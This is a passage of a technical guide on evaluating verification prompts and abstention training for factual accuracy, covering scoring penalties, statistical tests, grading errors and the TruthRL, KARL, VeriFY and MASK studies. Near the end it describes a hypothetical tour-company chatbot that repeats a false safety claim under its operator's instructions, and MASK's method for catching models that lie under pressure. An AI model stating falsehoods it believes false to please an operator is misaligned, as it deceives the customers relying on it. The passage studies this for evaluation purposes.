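|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
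| Ordinary answers | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 | 55.5 | 15.0 | −66.0 |
| Only when samples agree | 14.8 | 1.7 | 83.4 | 14.8 | 13.1 | 9.7 |

Requiring agreement gives up nearly three quarters of the correct answers. It is far worse if errors do no harm, about equal if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and far better if an error does three times that much harm. A tester should choose *t* based on the intended use before seeing any results, then report the three counts so that readers can apply a different penalty.

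A low hallucination rate is not enough either. Artificial Analysis defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers that are not fully correct. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list (8%), presumably because it declines most questions it can't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's published scores imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong and 9% are partly correct or declined, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. It still has the highest net score because it answers many more questions correctly.

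The prompt in every arm must state the scoring rule, because models otherwise apply their own confidence thresholds for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that the open model Gemma 27B normally answers unless its confidence is below about 39%, and that it abstains more when an instruction sets a higher threshold. When Epoch AI gave models only the questions from SimpleQA Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

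In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that presents the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. If a short instruction can change how often models decline by this much, an experiment in which only the verification prompt mentions "not known" would mostly measure the effect of that permission. For the same reason, a tester who borrows a benchmark's questions should replace its standard prompt. Epoch AI's prompt now encourages guessing, while AA-Omniscience's already resembles the accuracy request because it instructs the model to answer only if it is confident.

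The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, also rewards guessing somewhat less than it used to. Raschka notes that it now gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%.

### Counting the answers that changed

Since all arms answer the same questions, a tester can compare them one question at a time. Suppose the placebo prompt gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the verification prompt gets 730:

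| | Right with verification prompt | Wrong or declined with verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right with placebo | 670 | 30 |
| Wrong or declined with placebo | 60 | 240 |

The verification prompt fixes 60 answers and breaks 30. The other 910 come out the same way in both arms, so they can't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, the 90 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

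(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

The p-value is about 0.002, so a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand experiments if the prompts were equally good.

With 200 questions and the same rates, the prompt would fix 12 answers and break 6. The statistic is 6² / 18 = 2, and p is about 0.16. An exact calculation, which is better for such small numbers, gives 0.24. The gain is still 3 points, but the experiment is too small to distinguish it from chance. That doesn't show that the prompt has no effect. At these rates, an experiment needs nearly 800 questions to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

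The chemistry experiments in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* used this test. On the tasks that needed a calculation, the added check on the final quantity fixed 19 answers and broke 5 across four models, with an exact p-value of 0.0066. Qwen3-235B accounts for the whole net gain, rising from 73% to 100%, while the small changes in the other three cancelled out. The pooled result is evidence that the check can help, but not that it helps models in general, so a tester should report each model's results separately.

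McNemar's test records only whether each answer is right, so it can't compare penalised scores. To compare those, the tester can calculate the difference between two arms on each question, then draw random samples of the questions many times to see how much the average difference varies. The penalty can change the conclusion. With t = 0.75, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 4 points, so 60 such changes add 240. If the 30 broken answers became wrong, the score would fall by 120 points, but if they became "not known", it would fall by only 30.

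Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and each has a one in twenty chance of looking significant at the usual threshold even if no prompt has any effect. It helps to name one main comparison in advance, preferably the verification prompt in one message against the placebo. In the chemistry study, database-backed correction seemed to improve Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 99% on the half-lives of isotopes and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%, but neither gain remained significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

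### Other wordings and repeated runs

A result from one wording may be about that wording and not about checking. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, show how large such effects can be. They put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repeating each question 100 times with each of four prompts. One comparison removed the sentence that told the model how to format its answer. The size of the effect depended on how many of the 100 attempts had to be right for a question to count as passed:

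| Gain from the formatting sentence (percentage points) | All 100 right | At least 90 right | At least 51 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.1 | 10.1 | −1.5 |

The sentence made the models much more consistent but did not clearly change how many questions they usually got right. A tester could therefore report the same runs as a large improvement or as none, depending on the pass mark. The pass mark should depend on how the answers will be used. A program that acts on every answer needs consistency, but someone who asks several times and takes the most common answer only needs most of the answers to be right.

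Meincke and colleagues also compared a polite request with an order. On GPT-4o, the two wordings showed no significant difference overall, but on single questions their success rates differed by as much as 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. A few well-chosen examples could therefore seem to prove that either wording was better. The models tested are old and do not reason at length before answering, so the differences may be larger or smaller today, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust demonstrations that use only a handful of questions.

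A tester can write three or more wordings for each arm and average their results. If three versions of a verification prompt gain 4, 1 and −2 points over the placebo, the average gain is 1 point, and reporting only the best version would be misleading. Epoch AI compared nine candidate instructions and the bare question on all 1,000 questions with 12 models before choosing its standard wording. This is a sensible way to set a common prompt, but choosing the best of nine verification prompts and measuring its gain on the same questions would overstate the effect. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt in a pilot with different questions.

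Even identical prompts give different results from one run to the next. *Scientific Agents* compared a system prompt that described a profession with a baseline on 280 questions, three times. The differences were 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points, so the first run alone would have shown a gain more than twice the average of the three. Results vary less on larger question sets. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions, ten times on several models, and its net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. This figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.005 equals half a point on the published scale, because a single question moves the published score by more than 0.005.

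Three runs of the same 1,000 questions still test only 1,000 questions, so the tester should average the runs for each question before calculating the uncertainty. All arms should run during the same period because, as *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) points out, the same prompt can give different results with different versions of a model. The tester should also run the ordinary arm instead of relying on published scores. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of science questions, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspects that differences in prompts and settings explain the gap.

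### Grading the answers

Graders should not know which arm an answer comes from. Answers from a verification prompt often contain a list of checks or the label "(unconfirmed)", which reveals their arm, and graders may score an answer more generously if it looks checked. A program can extract the final answers, remove these traces and shuffle the answers from all arms together.

The experiment needs a rule for scoring claims labelled "unconfirmed". "During its construction 73 workers died (unconfirmed)" could count as an answer or as an abstention. Haas and colleagues count a hedged answer as an attempt if it commits to one candidate, and as no attempt if it lists several without choosing. By that rule the sentence is an answer and loses points if it is false. If labelled claims counted as abstentions, a model could label everything and never lose points for an error.

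Most large experiments use a language model as the grader. Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in one such grader by having it grade the same answers ten times and reading the answers whose grades varied. It was unreliable when a correct answer came with extra information, when a number was only approximately right, and when the answer avoided the question or suggested that the information did not exist. It also marked an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers wrong because the answer key gave 8,282, so the team rewrote the key to accept anything between 8,199 and 8,365. A key can also omit a valid answer, so a mismatch does not prove a hallucination, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns.

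Other precautions are to test several graders against human judgments and to average repeated grades. Jackson and colleagues ran such a test before choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cheng and colleagues take three grades per answer and allow the grader to choose "unknown". Averaging reduces random errors but does not correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

A grading error that affects one arm more than the others can create a false difference, while one that affects all arms equally usually makes a real difference harder to see. In the chemistry study's test on physical constants, the first grading showed accuracy rising from 84% to 99% after the database check, but nearly all of this rise came from a fault in the program that read the numbers. With the fault repaired, accuracy was 95.0% before the check and 95.7% after it. The program had failed to read some correct first answers, and the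 correction step made the model restate them in a form the program could read. Verification prompts carry the same risk because they usually end by having the model rewrite its answer.

Unreadable answers also affected another arm. When the models received the correct molecular formula in ordinary text, only 0.3% of the formulas that the program could read were wrong. Counting every answer without a readable formula as a failure raised the figure to 43%, although about two thirds of those answers contained the correct formula somewhere. Both figures are useful, but comparing the first for one arm with the second for another would lead to an absurd conclusion.

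Checking the grades by hand is manageable. In the McNemar example, only 90 of the 1,000 questions have different outcomes in the two arms, and the test result depends only on those 90. Two people could grade the 180 answers to these questions in a day or two. They should also check the answers to a random sample of the other questions, because a grading error can make different outcomes look the same.

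### Cost, and what to fix in advance

A small gain may not be worth its price, so *From Prompting to Engineering* counts cost as part of the evaluation. The simplest measure is the extra cost for each additional correct answer. Invented figures for 1,000 questions show how it works:

| Arm | Correct answers | Total cost | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 690 | $2 | – |
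| Steps in one prompt | 730 | $8 | 15 cents, compared with ordinary |
| Steps in separate calls | 740 | $20 | $1.20, compared with one prompt |

Comparing separate calls only with the ordinary prompt would give a cost of 36 cents per additional correct answer and hide how expensive the last ten answers are. The calculation has to use the net gain, which is the number of answers the prompt fixed minus the number it broke. The same money could also pay for several samples and a majority vote, or for a better model, so these alternatives are worth comparing too.

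Before the main test, the researcher should finalize the wordings, questions, answer key, scoring rule, grading instructions and main comparison. Publishing a hash of these files, a short code that changes if the files do, lets others confirm that nobody edited them afterwards. The chemistry team did this for its answer key and the settings of its checking program. It still had to repair how its grading program graded the physical constants, but it reported the results from before and after, so readers can see what the repair changed.

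An experiment with five arms, 1,000 questions and three runs requires 15,000 final answers. Using a different wording in each run tests three wordings without requiring more answers, but the effect of the wording then can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs.

The plan should also state what would count as failure. Suppose the verification prompt beats the ordinary prompt but does no better than the placebo. Users may still want it, but the experiment gives no evidence that checking caused the gain, and a shorter prompt that just has the model write more might work as well.

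## Prompted checking compared with training for factual accuracy

A verification prompt relies on abilities the model already has, while fine-tuning can change those abilities. It can shift the confidence level below which the model answers "I don't know", improve how well it tells its right answers from its wrong ones, and lead it to check answers without being told to. These changes also affect users who have never heard of verification prompts.

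Researchers have mostly tested training for factual accuracy on open models from 2024 and early 2025 with 1 to 12 billion weights, which they can retrain on a few GPUs. Most of the tests on factual questions compare training with a prompt that lets the model decline to answer but includes no checking steps. Better results from training in these tests therefore don't show that it is better than a verification prompt.

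### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest method first identifies the questions the model can't answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the whole set. This procedure follows R-Tuning, an earlier method.

Fine-tuning without this replacement makes hallucination worse. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the reference answer to every question, it never declined to answer, and its share of wrong answers across four question sets rose from 53% to 75%. It had learned to answer even when its weights did not contain the fact. Its share of correct answers also fell, from 32% to 25%, probably in part because it had learned to answer without reasoning first.

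With the "I don't know" labels, wrong answers fell to 34%, but correct answers also fell, to 20%. The fine-tuned model also declined questions very different from those in its training data. It declined 91% of the GSM8K school maths problems and got 2% right, down from 83% before training.

### Rewards for correct answers and abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The scoring rule with a 50% threshold uses the same points.

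The training method compares several attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes four attempts at "Who designed the Forth Bridge?" If two attempts wrongly name Bouch and two abstain, the average reward is −0.5. Abstaining has an advantage of +1, so it becomes more likely. If two attempts correctly name Fowler and Baker and two abstain, the average is +0.5. Abstaining then has an advantage of −1, so it becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong and to answer those it can get right.

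The reward for abstaining also sets how confident the model should be before it answers. If abstaining earns *a* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a) / 2.

Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved web pages:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
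|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

All three versions answered more questions correctly than the untrained model and gave far fewer wrong answers. But the developer has to choose the threshold before training, and every user then gets the same one. A prompt can state a different threshold for a quiz than for a question about a medicine, though the model may not follow it accurately.

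Larger models gained less. On CRAG, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones rose by 25.5 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.9 for one with 32 billion and 8.5 for one with 70 billion. The gain for today's strongest models may be smaller still.

A better prompt might have achieved some of this gain too. The baseline prompt told the model to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, but did not mention that a wrong answer would lose a point. Epoch AI's experience with SimpleQA Verified shows how much a sentence about scoring can change the abstention rate. The untrained model could also do better than its single answers showed. When Wei and colleagues took the most common of several answers, the model gave more correct answers, more abstentions and fewer wrong answers as the number of samples grew.

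Training also depends on a reliable grader. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that graded the answers, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly. Presumably the program marked so many correct answers as wrong that answering no longer earned more reward than declining.

### How training can teach a model to decline everything

Even with a good grader, a reward of 0 for abstaining can make a model abstain too often early in training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that in most groups of attempts that mixed abstentions with answers, all the answers were wrong. Abstaining then scores above the group's average, so training on each such group makes the model abstain more, including on questions it could have answered. Once every attempt at a question is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns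 nothing further from it. In one run, the model ended up declining every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) deals with the same kind of collapse.

KARL rewards an abstention only if none of the attempts at that question was correct. If at least one was, it scores the abstention the same as a wrong answer. To keep the model from abstaining too much early on, KARL gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else on half the questions in the first stage of training. When the whole first stage used that reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reward.

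These results are for Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval. All training used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, so the other two columns show how well the training transfers to new topics.

| Correct / wrong (%) | Natural Questions | Biomedical questions | School science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits abstention | 38.7 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 24.8 / 18.4 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 1.9 |
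| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

On biomedical questions, TruthRL lowered the share of correct answers by nearly 17 points, while KARL did not lower it and still removed more than three quarters of the wrong answers. However, KARL gives more wrong answers than TruthRL in every column, so TruthRL could be the better choice where errors are very harmful. Gao and colleagues ran TruthRL themselves on their own training data. In the original TruthRL tests, the same model lost almost no correct answers on Natural Questions (43.9% before training on CRAG and 43.8% after), so the loss depends heavily on the details of training.

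In the row for rewarding only correct answers, correct answers rose by almost 18 points on Natural Questions and by 10 on the biomedical questions. Abstention can't explain these gains. The model was not trained on the biomedical questions, so training must have made it better at producing facts it had already stored, or at giving them in a form the grader accepted. With KARL, most of the gain is lost, but the model gives fewer wrong answers.

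KARL's test for whether the model can answer a question is crude, because one lucky guess in a group of attempts counts as much as a full set of correct answers. *CalibraRL* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the other attempts are correct, and adds a penalty for misplaced confidence.

### VeriFY: training on the checking steps

The methods so far train the model on when to abstain but don't teach it a way of checking. VeriFY, which Altinisik and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute present in *Do I Really Know?*, fine-tunes a model on written examples of checks. Each example, which they call a trace, comes from a sequence close to Chain-of-Verification:

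1. The model answers a question.
2. A stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a verification question.
3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its draft.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and its answer in view.
5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with an abstention.

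In one trace, the model is asked who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, and its draft answer is Eisenhower. It then answers a verification question about who held office in the year the strip first appeared, this time correctly naming Truman. It answers Truman again when it returns to the original question, finds that this conflicts with its draft, and ends with "I do not have sufficient knowledge to answer this question." Chain-of-Verification would have let the model correct its draft, but VeriFY teaches it to decline whenever its answers conflict, even if the check has produced the right one.

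Altinisik's team kept only traces in which the draft was correct and the answers agreed, or the draft was wrong and the answers conflicted. This filter needs a reference answer for every question, which a user checking a new claim doesn't have. It also excludes from training any example in which the model repeats its mistake and wrongly confirms it.

The trained model writes the whole trace in one pass, so the draft is in its context when it answers the verification question, as in the joint form of Chain-of-Verification. But the answers it was trained on were produced separately, without the draft in context. Training might therefore teach it to ignore the draft when answering, which would be an advantage over a single-message prompt.

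### Leaving false stages out of the loss

Training on these traces is a problem because many contain false statements. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every part of an example more likely, so training on the *Peanuts* trace would teach the model to write "Eisenhower" in its draft as well as to notice the conflict.

VeriFY avoids this by changing the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token adds −log *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token after everything before it. Reducing the loss raises those probabilities. VeriFY adds up the terms only for stages that contain no false answer:

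loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier text), over tokens in stages not marked false

The false draft stays in the text, so the model still learns how to respond to it, but training no longer makes the draft more likely. A stricter version, span masking, masks everything up to and including the last false stage. In the *Peanuts* trace, both versions mask only the draft. If the second answer had also been false, span masking would have left only the comparison and the abstention unmasked.

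Leaving these stages out has a small benefit, but it does not reduce false statements in every model. On TriviaQA questions, Gemma-2-9B gave 6.6% wrong answers and 70.5% correct answers after training on complete traces, compared with 10.0% and 74.7% with span masking. This may be because the model trained on complete traces wrote more false drafts, found more conflicts and declined more often. Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones with span masking.

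### Counting unnecessary abstentions

Some abstentions replace a wrong answer and others a correct one. To separate them, Altinisik's team compared each method with the same model before training. If the original model answered a question correctly and the new version declines it, they count the abstention as unnecessary. Recall is then

recall = correct answers / (correct answers + unnecessary abstentions).

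For Gemma-2-9B with span masking, the measure is 74.7 / (74.7 + 4.5), or about 94%. It is easy to calculate, but it counts the original model's lucky guesses as knowledge. It also leaves out questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, so it can miss damage unrelated to abstention.

The next table compares VeriFY with two other methods on TriviaQA. For trained abstention, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with refusals before fine-tuning. In the version of self-consistency used here, which needs no training, the model declines to answer if fewer than half of several further samples support its first answer. The last two columns apply the scoring rule from the section on experiments, with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

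| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unnecessary abstentions (%) | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | | | |
| Before training | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| Trained abstention | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 62.7 | 40.1 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 64.7 | 44.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
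| Before training | 79.9 | 14.8 | – | 65.1 | 35.5 |
| Trained abstention | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 52.1 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 75.8 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 66.1 | 46.7 |

With Gemma, VeriFY reduced wrong answers by 12 points and correct answers by 2.3 points. Trained abstention reduced wrong answers by three points more than VeriFY did, but it lost more than five times as many correct answers. Self-consistency, which needs no training, came very close to VeriFY.

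The exact gap between them is uncertain. Self-consistency can only keep the first answer or decline, so its correct answers and unnecessary abstentions should total the original 77.0%. They total 78.4%, which suggests the two figures come from different runs or gradings.

Llama's results are less favourable to VeriFY, which removed 5.1 points of wrong answers but also lost 4.1 points of correct ones. If an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, the model scores only one point more than before training. Self-consistency lost over 21 points of correct answers, but it left so few errors that it scores best when each error subtracts three points.

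Self-consistency may also have been at a disadvantage. The tested model had to judge whether its own samples agreed, and Altinisik's team report that the smaller Llama and Qwen models often did this badly. VeriFY had learned from the judgments of the much larger Gemma-3-27B. Giving self-consistency the same judge would make the comparison fairer.

### VeriFY on other questions

All the models had trained only on TriviaQA. These are Gemma-2-9B's results on three other sets, where HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts and FreshQA includes recent ones:

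| Precision / recall (%) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.2 / – | 53.5 / – | 50.0 / – |
| Trained abstention | 64.9 / 42.4 | 70.5 / 60.2 | 67.2 / 61.2 |
| Self-consistency | 55.9 / 79.3 | 62.3 / 84.8 | 54.8 / 90.9 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 54.3 / 81.9 | 62.2 / 88.8 | 56.4 / 84.1 |

VeriFY raised precision by 6 to 10 points on all three sets, so the effect carries over. The paper's claim that VeriFY consistently hallucinates less than the other methods does not fit these figures. Trained abstention has higher precision on all three sets, though it loses many more answers, and self-consistency does about as well as VeriFY.

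The effect almost disappeared with Llama-3.1-8B. Precision rose from 84.4% to 88.7% on TriviaQA, but only from 66.0% to 68.1% on Natural Questions and from 45.5% to 47.0% on FreshQA. On HotpotQA, precision fell slightly, from 49.9% to 49.2%. Correct answers there fell by 4.1 points and wrong answers by 3.5 points, much as if the model had declined questions at random.

### Whether checking has to be learned in training

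*Do I Really Know?* concludes that a model must learn during training to reason about its uncertainty and that a prompt can't impose this. In the experiment behind this conclusion, the researchers placed an unrelated question and its answer, drawn at random from the same dataset, before the question the model had to answer. A second version also included the model's draft. Neither version included an instruction to check anything, so the experiment did not test a verification prompt.

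Gemma-2-9B's F1 was 83.8% with the unrelated text and 87.4% when the draft was added, compared with 91.2% for VeriFY. The table's precision and recall columns appear to be swapped. It lists a precision of 99.7% for the version with the draft, though the model's precision without any intervention was 77.8%. If the columns are swapped, the actual precision would be 77.9%, so the inserted text would have barely changed it. F1 is the same either way. The experiment shows that irrelevant text is a poor substitute for training, but it doesn't test a well-made verification prompt.

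Other results in the paper count against the conclusion. Self-consistency, which uses the untrained model, came close to VeriFY with Gemma-2-9B. The model's answers therefore already contained much of the information needed to spot its errors. Untrained models also produced the traces by following prompts, although a stronger model wrote the questions with access to the reference answer. The share of traces that passed the filter would give a rough upper estimate of how well prompted checking works in these models.

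A fair comparison would give the untrained model VeriFY's own steps, with a few sample traces to imitate, and tell it to decline if its two answers conflict. One version would put all the steps in a single message, and another would split them across separate calls. The prompts for both versions and for the trained model should state the same penalty for errors. Another control could be a model fine-tuned on traces whose verification questions are about a different topic. If that model did as well as VeriFY, it would have learned when to abstain without depending on the content of its checks.

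VeriFY's results measure the accuracy of the answers, so they don't show that the trained model uses its checks. The model might detect that a draft answer is unreliable and then write a conflicting verification answer because the training examples did so. Changing the verification answer partway through a trace, as in the tests with altered results, would show whether the final decision depends on it.

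The paper's comparison of question types is more useful for writing prompts. Altinisik's team trained models on nine types separately. For the false claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, a reworded question asks which city is the seat of the national government, while a reversed question asks which country has Toronto as its capital. Training on reworded questions gave the highest F1 with both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, though by less than a point. Unlike most of the other types, reworded questions leave out the claimed answer, which agrees with the advice in the revised prompt. Combining up to about four types improved results, but adding more brought no further gain.

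### Training models to judge their own solutions

Most work on trained self-verification uses mathematics, where a program can check whether a solution reached the right answer. The most common training rewards only correct solutions. According to *Trust, But Verify* (2025), this can lead to "superficial self-reflection", where a model appears to check its work but can't reliably find the flaws. *FABSVer* (2026) says such models are often overconfident.

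*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trained separate copies of three Qwen2.5 models, some to solve problems and others only to judge solutions. The judging copies saw their own solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and earned a reward when their verdict was correct. All the models then judged solutions that another model had written:

| Verdicts that were correct (%) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
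|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to solve problems did not make the two smaller models better judges. It did help the largest model, which improved almost as much as the copy trained to judge, so solving and judging may not be separate skills in larger models.

The same paper includes a prompted baseline. The 1.5B model solved each problem several times and judged its own solutions, and a program combined these verdicts with a majority vote. Before training, adding the verdicts changed accuracy by +0.2, −0.1, −3.6 and 0 points on four sets of problems. After the model was trained to judge, the changes on the same sets were +1.2, +1.4, 0 and +3.4 points, though the last gain is a single problem out of 30. The untrained model's checks therefore made little difference or lowered accuracy,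 and training made them slightly useful.

Training a model to judge solutions also improved the solutions it wrote. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.4% on six sets of problems after training only to judge, compared with 38.9% after training to solve. The model trained to judge wrote about a quarter as much text. Alternating the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3%. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains both skills in one process and also reports better results when the model checks its own solutions.

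*S²R* (2025) found a different limit of prompting while collecting examples of checks. The researchers told several models to verify a solution without solving the problem again, but most solved it again anyway. The researchers eventually used a version of GPT-4 that followed the instruction and could, for instance, work backwards from the answer. Later models may do better, but this result is a reason to look at what a model actually does in its checking step.

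These results apply only partly to names and dates, because those have no argument to inspect. Practice in judging might still help a model detect when it hasn't learned a fact.

### Practical differences

The figures for training in this table come from TruthRL, KARL and VeriFY:

| | Verification prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No set-up beyond writing and testing it, but more text or more calls for every question | About 12 hours on 4 GPUs for one VeriFY model, plus the work of making the traces |
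| Speed | Slower answers, especially with separate calls or searches | No extra steps for trained abstention; VeriFY still writes out a check before each answer |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed, unless the developer does the training |
| New topics | The steps apply to any topic, but the model's ability to check varies | Uneven: KARL kept its correct answers on biomedical questions, but VeriFY did little for Llama outside trivia |
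| Loss of correct answers | Depends on false alarms; an "(unconfirmed)" label avoids deletions | On trivia, 2–4 points with VeriFY and 10–13 with trained abstention |
| Revision | Edit the text and test it again | Make new data and retrain |

A trained check can be hard to revise because traces made for one model may not suit another. When Gemma-2-9B trained on traces from a Qwen model, it declined only about 1.5% of questions and its precision rose by 2 points. Traces from a smaller Gemma model raised its precision by about 8 points. A developer who switches to a different family of models may therefore have to make new traces. A prompt takes seconds to copy, though it also needs testing on the new model.

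An individual user can usually only write a prompt. Training makes more sense for a company whose model answers millions of similar short questions, since the cost is spread over all of them and trained abstention adds no delay. Long answers are a weak point of these training methods. KARL's rewards recognize only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which suits long or open-ended text poorly, according to the KARL paper. A verification prompt can split a long answer into claims and keep those that pass the check.

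### Using both

Training and prompts combine best when each does something the other can't. Training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, while a search prompt can find the missing fact. The TruthRL experiments give some idea of the combined effect, although they supplied the model with documents instead of telling it how to search. These are Llama-3.1-8B's averages over four sets of questions:

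| Correct / wrong (%) | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits abstention | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Documents alone raised correct answers by 5.6 points and did not reduce wrong answers. With training, documents raised correct answers by 13.4 points, and wrong answers fell slightly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train models to decline to answer when the searches they run fail. Precision rose by up to 10.3 points, with a small loss of correct answers.

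Abstention training could also help with step 4 of the revised prompt, where the model may write "not known", because the questions in that step resemble the short ones used in training. The combination is untested.

Developers have less reason to prompt a model to check facts from memory if it has already learned to do so. With fewer errors left to correct, the second check is more likely to add more errors than it removes, as the error equation shows. Developers should compare the trained model with and without the prompt before paying for the extra text.

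A prompt can also be the first stage of training. The developer tests the steps as a prompt, then fine-tunes the model on the checks that reached the right verdict, much as VeriFY and S²R do. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes using VeriFY's traces and "I don't know" examples to train Fanar-27B, an Arabic-centred model from the same institute as VeriFY. Fanar-27B scored 59.5 on a group of hallucination tests, compared with 45.7 to 50.8 for four other Arabic-centred models. The models differ in size, data and much of their training, so we can't tell from the scores how much the traces contributed. Developers can also switch off Fanar's written reasoning to get faster or more tightly formatted answers, but this may switch off the learned check as well.

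## Prompting and training for honesty

Checking steps and abstention training both deal with facts that a model never learned or can't recall reliably. But a model can also have the right information and say something else because an instruction or its training leads it to. This is a failure of honesty, and asking the model for the fact again may not change its answer.

Suppose a tour company runs a chatbot whose system prompt tells the model to keep customers cheerful and to present the Forth Bridge as a triumph without accidents. A customer asks whether anyone died building it, and the model drafts "No, nobody did." It then follows a verification prompt and writes the question "How many workers died during the construction of the Forth Bridge?" The company's instructions still apply, so the model may well answer "none" and mark the claim "agree", leaving the false answer in place even though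 it carried out every verification step.

Separate checking helps only if the new conversation omits the company's instructions, which someone using the company's app can't remove. A customer who asked a different chatbot the same question might get "73" and discover the problem, but nothing would prompt the tour company's model to correct its answer.

### How MASK separates belief from statement

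*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this kind of comparison. It uses a standard definition of lying, in which the speaker says something they believe is false and intends the listener to accept it. It calls the model's statement S and its belief B, and records a lie when S ≠ B. B is the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to deceive. This definition avoids the question of whether a language model really believes anything.

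The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers can't train on them. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

1. The model responds to a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to misstate the fact. For the poverty rate, this might be a request to write a press statement for a politician who claims to have ended poverty.
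2. Without the pressure, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes/no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A second language model reads each response and records which version of the proposition it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares S with B to measure honesty, and B with the truth to measure accuracy.

For the poverty example, the main outcomes are:

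| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest, with an accurate belief |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie, with an accurate belief |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest, with an inaccurate belief |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasion, not counted as a lie |
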